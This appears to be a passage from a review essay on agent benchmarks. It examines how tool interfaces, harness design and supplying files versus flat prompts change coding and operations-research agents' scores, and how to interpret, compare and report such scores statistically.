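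The agent's editing command replaced a range of lines, displayed the result and rejected changes that broke the syntax. On 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with the complete interface and 10.3% without the editing command, although it could still change files through the shell. The difference of 23 tasks is more than twice its standard error. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines at a time lowered the score to 12.7%. A search tool that displayed matches one by one lowered it to 12.0%, below the 15.7% the agent scored with no special search tool. The agent tended to go through every match, which used up its budget or context window.

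Yang and colleagues also report one of the clearest reversals in the order of two models. On the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, they compared SWE-agent with an earlier method in which a search system pasted relevant files into a prompt and the model wrote a fix in one reply:

| Model | Selected files in prompt | SWE-agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 10.46% | +6.67 |
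| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 12.47% | +11.16 |

Each model's lead is more than twice its standard error. But Yang and colleagues developed the interface for GPT-4 Turbo, which may have given it an advantage. Claude 3 Opus was also more expensive to run, so the limit of $4 per task may have ended more of its attempts early.

These models are now very old. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tested whether the design of the tools still matters for newer ones. (This is not the Xu group that wrote *From model to agent*.) They gave three models ten attempts at each of 65 software issues with each of six interfaces, for a total of 11,700 runs. The baseline was a plain shell. Four other designs added one of the following to it:

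- simple commands for searching, viewing, replacing and creating text
- a search tool that accepted questions in ordinary language
- a log for recording hypotheses
- a scratchpad for notes

In the sixth design, the agent did everything by writing Python code.

Xu and colleagues kept the agents' capabilities as similar as possible. For example, the language search was a helper agent that used ordinary shell commands. Each model's success rate was broadly similar across all six designs, but nearly everything else they measured changed with at least one design.

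One such measure was consistency. Pass^*k* is the chance that *k* attempts at a task all succeed. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Suppose one agent solves half of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, while another solves every task in five of ten attempts. Both have an average success rate of 50%. But pass^5 is 50% for the first agent and 1/252, or about 0.4%, for the second.

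Adding the simple commands raised pass^5 for Qwen3Coder-30B from 4.6% to 10.6%. It raised the other two models' scores by less than two points, so the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3Coder-30B narrowed from 25 to about 21 points. The simple commands seem to have helped by preventing slips. They cut Qwen3Coder-30B's broken edits from an average of 1.64 per run with the plain shell to 0.19, and almost eliminated its malformed commands.

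Xu and colleagues repeated this comparison for the two open models with 30 attempts per issue and found similar gains. This averages out much of the variation between attempts, but there are still only 65 issues, so a gain of 1.4 points for Kimi K2.5 is equivalent to about one issue. On another set of tasks, the commands again improved consistency, more for Qwen3Coder-30B than for Kimi.

The language search mainly affected which files the agents read. They opened more of the relevant files, by 4.6 to 6.4 percentage points depending on the model, but also more irrelevant ones, and their final fixes were about as varied as before. Python mainly affected efficiency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 55 steps on average instead of 80, because it could combine several operations in one piece of code. The simple commands cut Qwen3Coder-30B's input tokens by 32% but increased those of the other two models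 by 20%. These stronger models had already been combining operations in the shell, and separate commands split that work into more steps. The log and scratchpad had little effect, as the agents mostly used them to record what they would have written anyway.

### When the tools decide the ranking

The similar success rates in that experiment don't carry over to every model. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, gave four models either a full set of tools, including a shell, or little more than the shell. They used the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. These are the percentages solved:

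| Model | SWE-bench, full set | SWE-bench, shell | Terminal-Bench, full set | Terminal-Bench, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

On SWE-bench, Mistral led the largest Nemotron model by 2.8 points with the full set and trailed it by 24 with the shell. Chance could explain the lead but not the deficit. Mistral lost 23.2 points when it switched from the full set to the shell, more than any model lost from using files in OR-Space. So, at least for some models, the choice of file interface can matter as much as the choice between files and a prompt.

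With only the shell, the smallest Nemotron model often called tools that had been removed, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs ended after such calls. Mistral instead ended 32.8% of its shell-only SWE-bench runs without editing any file, compared with 1.2% when it had the full set of tools. On Terminal-Bench, Mistral scored higher with only the shell, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even with the full set, it used the shell for 72% of its workspace actions on Terminal-Bench, compared with 40% on SWE-bench, so it relied less on the other tools there.

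This may explain why Xu and colleagues saw so little change in success rates. Their three models could apparently do the work through a shell, whereas some of Fan and colleagues' models depended on particular tools. The full tool set also checked edited code automatically and prevented the agent from changing files it hadn't read, so the comparison covers more than the tools themselves.

Fan and colleagues also varied how the harness handled long histories, which affected the spread of scores even more. With a 32,000-token window and the history left unshortened, the four models scored between 6.4% and 12.6% on SWE-bench, and the largest Nemotron model came last. On average, 79% of runs ended because the window overflowed. When the harness removed old tool output and summarized the rest, scores ranged from 21.2% to 63.8%, and the models ranked in the same order as with the full set in the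 table.

### Does extra context help weaker agents most?

If weaker models lose more when they have to explore, giving them some of the relevant information in advance might narrow the gaps between models. *CodeScout* (Suri, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that explores the code before the agent starts. The system selects up to 15 relevant parts of the repository, analyses each one and rewrites the bug report to include steps to reproduce the problem and hints about where to look. The agent still works with files, but its prompt already contains some of the information it would otherwise have to find.

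Suri and colleagues conclude that the gains are largest for weaker agents. Their detailed results with SWE-agent on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified don't fit this well:

| Model | Original report | Rewritten report | Gain in bugs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 114 | 125 | +11 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 183 | 207 | +24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 194 | 209 | +15 |

The weakest model's score rose by the fewest bugs, but its relative gain of 9.6% was larger than GPT-5-mini's 7.7% and smaller than Qwen3 Coder's 13.1%. The spread in scores grew slightly, from 80 bugs to 84, while Qwen3 Coder nearly caught up with GPT-5-mini. Each gain is less than twice its standard error if we treat the scores as separate samples, so the order of the gains is uncertain.

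DeepSeek R1 got much better at finding the right file and function to change, but it evidently couldn't turn most of that improvement into working fixes. When told to write the extra context themselves during the task, all three agents solved fewer bugs than with the original report. Qwen3 Coder's total fell the most, to 158.

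## What a score obtained under one interface measures

On OR-Space's Build tasks, `gpt-4o` scored 25% with files and 44% with a flat prompt. Someone could quote either figure as a measure of how well the model formulates optimization problems. More runs would make both figures more precise, but the choice between them depends on which ability the score is supposed to represent.

### Construct validity

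Educational testers have dealt with this problem for decades. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself, so the same test can support one conclusion and not another. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language models and describes it as essential for benchmarks of abstract abilities such as reasoning.

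According to Messick, a test can fail in two main ways. It can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, as a driving test without any parking would, which is called construct underrepresentation. Or its scores can partly reflect something other than that ability, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. This can make scores too low, as when poor readers take a history test written in difficult prose, or too high, as when a reading test uses a famous passage that some people already know.

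Whether a demand is foreign depends on the purpose of the test. If an employer uses the history test only to predict who will do well in a job that also involves difficult reading, Messick counts the difficult prose as relevant. File handling works the same way:

| What the score is supposed to measure | Score with files | Score with a flat prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a business problem into mathematics | Too low for models that stumble over paths and column names | Closer to the target |
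| Doing an analyst's work from a client's folder | Closer to the target | Too high, because it leaves out finding and opening the files |

The file and flat-prompt scores on Build differ by about 8 points on average, and which score is in error depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues want to know whether an agent can do reliable operations-research work across a workspace, so for OR-Space the gap is an error in the flat-prompt score. If a reader instead quotes the file scores as a measure of mathematical skill, the gap is an error in those scores.

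*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should also do well on the other. Across the six models in OR-Space's comparison, file and flat-prompt scores correlate at 0.997 on Build and 0.99 on Revise-code. Across the ten models in McMillan's database study, the correlation is only 0.62, although it rises to 0.88 without the two models that lost the most with files.

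Either interface would have worked for comparing those six models on Build. But a correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores, and it can be high because strong models tend to be good at everything. Build and Revise scores also correlate strongly, even though the tasks are different.

### File handling as part of the work

The best case for testing with files comes from Workspace-Bench, a benchmark by Tang and colleagues, who studied 154 real task scenarios from Lark, ByteDance's office platform. Agents handled menus and tool calls well, but they missed information and contradicted themselves when working with large, scattered collections of documents. To write a client proposal, for example, an agent has to combine the client's profile, past messages and the company's own industry notes.

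Tang and colleagues built workspaces for five roles, such as a logistics manager and a software developer, with 74 file types and up to 20 GB of material. For each of the 388 tasks, they recorded which files it depends on and how those files are related. A grader checks about 19 points per task. Some of these are intermediate decisions, because an agent can write a convincing summary from an out-of-date version of a document. If someone pastes the right version into a prompt, the model doesn't have to choose it.

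Tang and colleagues tested five models in each of three harnesses. The average score was 45.1%, ranging from 57.6% on easy tasks to 40.5% on hard ones. The best combination of model and harness reached nearly 60%, compared with 80.7% for people working with an agent. They identify understanding varied file types and tracing versions as the main weaknesses.

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) also argues, more generally, that professional exams test what language models are already good at, while lawyers don't spend their working days answering exam questions.

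This is a good argument for including files, but it doesn't show how much of an agent's failure is due to them. The hard tasks in Workspace-Bench may also require harder reasoning. A prompt can't hold 20 GB of files for comparison, but a useful substitute would be to use the recorded dependencies to give the model only the files each task needs.

Using files also doesn't guarantee that a test is realistic. OR-Space's small workspaces require little searching, so they leave out much of what Workspace-Bench tests. OR-Space may also add a difficulty that the job doesn't have. An analyst who mistypes a path sees an error and corrects it. If OR-Space's agents couldn't run their scripts, they had no chance to see the error, so a failure caused by a mistyped path is irrelevant even to someone who considers file handling part of the job.

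### File handling as an extra demand

The opposite view is that files make it harder to measure the ability that matters. Its best support comes from developmental psychology. A child who has an ability can still fail a test of it because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

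Hu and Frank tested each ability in two ways. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it assigned to them, which doesn't require the model to understand a question. Models generally did better with the less demanding method, and its advantage was significantly larger for smaller models in three of the four areas tested. Hu and Frank stress that a test with fewer demands isn't necessarily easier. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas a word problem also requires the model to understand a story, so removing the story makes the test a purer measure of arithmetic.

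If files are such a demand, they should hurt weaker models more. Hu and Frank measure most of their gaps in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of correct answers. Applied to OR-Space, this gives the following gaps between the flat prompt and files:

| Model | Build | Revise-code |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1-pro | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
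| claude-sonnet-4.5 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| qwen3-max | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| gpt-4o | 0.86 | 0.58 |

On Build, the gap grows as the models get weaker, exactly as predicted. Revise-code doesn't follow this pattern, and the strongest model, `gemini-3.1-pro`, has the largest gap. That gap is imprecise because the model failed only six Revise-code tasks with the flat prompt, so it is more sensible to conclude that the pattern is absent there than that it is reversed.

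The bigger problem is that a prompt without tools adds demands of its own, because the model has to write a working program without running it. GPT-5.5 scored 35 points higher on BenchCAD when it could run and revise its program. By Hu and Frank's reasoning, the version with tools was the purer test of whether the model could reproduce a shape. Evaluators therefore have to determine which interface hides more ability for each kind of task.

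Removing demands can also leave too little to test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares harnesses that do different amounts of the agent's work in data-cleaning tasks. When the harness carried out every critical step, the models tied. When the models did everything, their scores differed clearly, but a weak model's score could reflect either a bad decision or a failure to write out the records. In an intermediate version, the harness did the mechanical work and the model made only the decision of interest. This separated the two kinds of failure, but the decision was too limited to tell the models apart.

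### One score for a model and its harness

A third view avoids the argument by crediting the score to the model and harness together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, defend it for long tasks and models of similar strength. (This is not the Zhang group behind *Recursive Language Models* or *DocFS*.) They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one shortened the history, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed calls. The full one also checked the agent's work, detected loops and could return to an earlier state. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

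| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance due to the harness was 7.8 times that due to the model.

That ratio depends a lot on the study's design. Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. They don't claim that the ratio holds elsewhere, and the two influences are closer in size in other comparisons. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites Claw-SWE-Bench, where the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. Even so, a harness effect of that size is too large to leave out of a report.

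Official guidance is moving in the same direction. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, leaves agent evaluations out of its best-practice guidance because they raise further issues, such as the design of the harness and the configuration of the agent's sandbox. It refers evaluators to a document by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST invited comments on a draft of that document until March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. In separate advice on cheating, NIST suggests standardizing what agents may and may not do on each benchmark, partly to make results comparable.

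Zhang and colleagues accept the objection that separating the model from the harness is artificial for customers, who use the two together. But someone who wants to compare models has to use the same harness for all of them or vary the harness systematically, and even a shared harness only gives a ranking for that harness.

The safest reading of a score is that it measures the model and harness together. This is also the least useful reading, because few people will use the model in exactly the harness that the benchmark used. To apply the score to their own setup, they need some idea of how it would change with the interface, which requires scores from more than one interface.

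### Dividing one score by the other

With two scores, a simple formula looks tempting. To solve a task with files, a model must be able to solve the problem and must also handle the files correctly, so perhaps

score with files = flat-prompt score × chance of handling the files correctly

The chance would then be one score divided by the other. For Build, this gives 25/44 = 0.57 for `gpt-4o` and 72/72 = 1 for `gemini-3.1-pro`. These ratios look like ratings of file handling that don't depend on mathematical skill.

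But `gemini-3.1-pro` didn't handle files perfectly, since Zhou and colleagues traced many of its Build failures to data mapping. The ratio evidently varies even for a single model, since on Revise-code it falls to 81/94 = 0.86 for `gemini-3.1-pro` and rises from 0.85 to 0.92 for `claude-sonnet-4.5`.

The formula's main flaw is the assumption that files can only take successes away. Let *a* be the number of tasks that a model solves under both interfaces, *b* the number that it solves only with the flat prompt, and *c* the number that it solves only with files. Then

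flat-prompt score = *a* + *b*

score with files = *a* + *c*

The chance that a task solved with the flat prompt is also solved with files is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The ratio of the scores, (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b*), overestimates this chance whenever *c* is above zero. If five of `gpt-4o`'s 25 successes with files were on tasks it failed with the flat prompt, the chance would be 20/44 = 0.45, not 0.57. For `gemini-3.1-pro`, the equal scores mean only that *b* and *c* are equal. Both could be anywhere from 0 to 28, and at 28 the chance would be 44/72 = 0.61.

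*c* could well be above zero, because an agent may be able to run its code, or may read a few relevant files more accurately than one long prompt. In the mobility study by García-Carrasco and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 4B passed 12.0% of its attempts with the task-only prompt and 77.3% with files. The ratio is 6.4, which can't be a probability because it exceeds 1. The task-only prompt left out the data, but the ratio can exceed 1 even when the prompt includes it. In McMillan's study, both conditions supplied the full schema, and `gpt-5-mini` had a ratio of 77.1/69.4 = 1.11.

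Results for each task, unlike published totals, can determine *a*, *b* and *c*. But a single run under each interface would still mix the effect of the interface with luck, because a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next under identical conditions.

### The missing condition

Files and flat prompts differ in two respects at once, namely whether the model gets the contents at the start and whether it has tools. Varying these separately gives four conditions:

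| | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Contents not supplied** | Task-only prompt | File system |
| **Contents supplied** | Full flat prompt | Flat prompt plus tools |

OR-Space compares the file system with the full flat prompt, which changes both whether the prompt contains the files' text and whether the model has tools. The mobility study compares the two conditions in the top row and adds a schema summary. Neither study includes a flat prompt with tools, where the model would have the text of every file in its first message and could also open the files, write programs and run them.

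With all four scores, each comparison along a row or column has a fairly clear meaning:

| Comparison | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|
| Full flat prompt − task-only prompt | The value of seeing the data for a model that can't act |
| File system − task-only prompt | The value of tools when the model must use them to see the data |
| Flat prompt plus tools − full flat prompt | The value of tools to a model that already has the data, mainly from running and correcting code |
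| Flat prompt plus tools − file system | The cost of having to find and read the files, minus any harm from the longer prompt |

The interface effect that Zhou and colleagues measured is the third of these differences minus the fourth:

files − flat = (flat plus tools − flat) − (flat plus tools − files)

Suppose a model scores 60% with files and 70% with the flat prompt, so the file interface lowers its score by 10 points. If it scores 72% when given both the contents and the tools, then the tools add 2 points and having to look things up takes away 12. If it instead scores 95%, the tools add 25 points and having to look things up takes away 35. In the first case, the designer could ignore the small benefit from the tools. In the second, the agent would do far better if the harness put the files in its prompt and let it keep the tools. OR-Space's published scores are compatible with either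 case.

Two other experiments have tested parts of the missing condition. The 35-point gain on BenchCAD estimates how much tools add when the model already has the material. Ma and colleagues gave agents with tools a description of their databases and found that it raised scores by 1 to 7 points. Neither experiment supplied the full contents of ordinary business files, but doing so is technically possible for workspaces as small as OR-Space's.

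The comparisons are fair only if everything else stays the same. In all four conditions, the files must be in the directory and the submitted program must load its data from them, so that no model can avoid the file paths. "Tools" covers both reading files and running code, so a fifth condition in which the agent can read files but not run code would help separate the two.

### Pairing and repeating the runs

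Every condition should use the same tasks, and the analysis should compare results task by task. Some tasks are hard under any interface, and a paired comparison keeps differences in difficulty from obscuring the interface's effect.

Suppose files lower a score from 70 to 60 out of 100 tasks. If we treated the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.7 points. If we know that the model lost 12 tasks and gained 2, the standard error is

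√(12 + 2 − (12 − 2)²/100) ≈ 3.6 points.

If it lost 20 and gained 10, the standard error is 5.4 points. The difference is 10 points in both cases, but the evidence is much stronger in the first.

Repeated runs are necessary because models are inconsistent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a study of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Several of the gaps on Build are about that size. Jarmak also describes a comparison of two agent configurations on five tasks. One led by 0.054 because it scored 0.300 higher on a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the lead had shrunk to 0.0035 (95% interval −0.0005 to 0.0074), and the difference on that task had disappeared.

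However, repeating tasks doesn't replace adding new ones. Jarmak averaged the three runs and still counted five observations, not fifteen. García-Carrasco and colleagues, who also count tasks, note that intervals based on individual attempts would typically be about 1.5 times narrower, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

Running 100 tasks five times under each of four conditions takes 2,000 attempts per model, which is a large but realistic number. *When Agents Fail* (2026) describes a comparison of models and harnesses that ran every configuration on the same tasks four times, and its main summary covers 35,472 scheduled attempts. The usual standard is much lower. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 papers on benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

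### What a report has to state

When two papers report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, readers often can't tell whether the difference comes from the harness, the settings, the choice of tasks or the grader. This common frustration led Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) to audit well-known papers on agent benchmarks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recommends that reports include at least the model version, the harness, the agent's permissions and environment, and the rules for retries and time limits. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar "Harness Card".

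For comparisons between files and prompts, four items matter most. The two main studies differ a lot in how well they cover them:

| Item | Mobility study | OR-Space |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read, write, edit, run a shell command, submit | "Filesystem tools", not listed |
| Limits | 150 turns, 150 tool calls, 90 minutes, 60 seconds per command | 120 seconds for the final script and a cap on output tokens, but no turn limit given |
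| Prompt contents | Task and required outputs, plus a summary of up to 6,000 characters in one condition | All document, table and program files in the flat prompt, with solver records unclear |
| Execution rights | Agent can run commands and see the output, without network access | Sandbox can run solvers and capture output, but it is unclear whether the agent sees it |

Small differences in settings can change what a score means. In OR-Space, the output cap was 16,384 tokens for `gpt-4o` and 32,768 for the other models. This probably made little difference for short scripts, but readers need to know the caps to consider whether it did. Results for each task and run should be public too, so that readers can calculate how many tasks a model gained and lost.

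### What one score supports

Many published scores will still come from a single interface. They support some claims and not others:

| Claim about a model | From a file score alone | From a flat-prompt score alone |
|---|---|---|
| It solved this share of the tasks in this harness | Yes | Yes |
| It will do about as well on similar work from a folder | Only if the folder, tools and limits are similar | No |
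| It can solve the underlying problems this often | Roughly, as a minimum | Roughly, as a minimum |
| Its failures show a lack of mathematical skill | No | No |
| Files lower or raise its score by a certain amount | No | No |

A score gives only a minimum for the model's skill at each step, because a failure doesn't show which step went wrong, while a success shows that every step was right, apart from the occasional lucky answer. For `gpt-4o`, the 25% with files would have been a misleading estimate of its skill at formulating problems, because it could formulate at least about 44 of the 100 correctly. Even 44% may be too low, since some of the 25 tasks it solved with files may not be among those 44, and some of its failures with the flat prompt may have been programming errors that a trial run would have exposed.

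Scores from different interfaces also shouldn't appear in the same ranking. On Build, `qwen3-max` solved 49% of the tasks with files and `gpt-4o` solved 44% with a flat prompt, so a ranking that mixed interfaces would put them five points apart. The gap is 16 points when both models use flat prompts and 24 when both use files.
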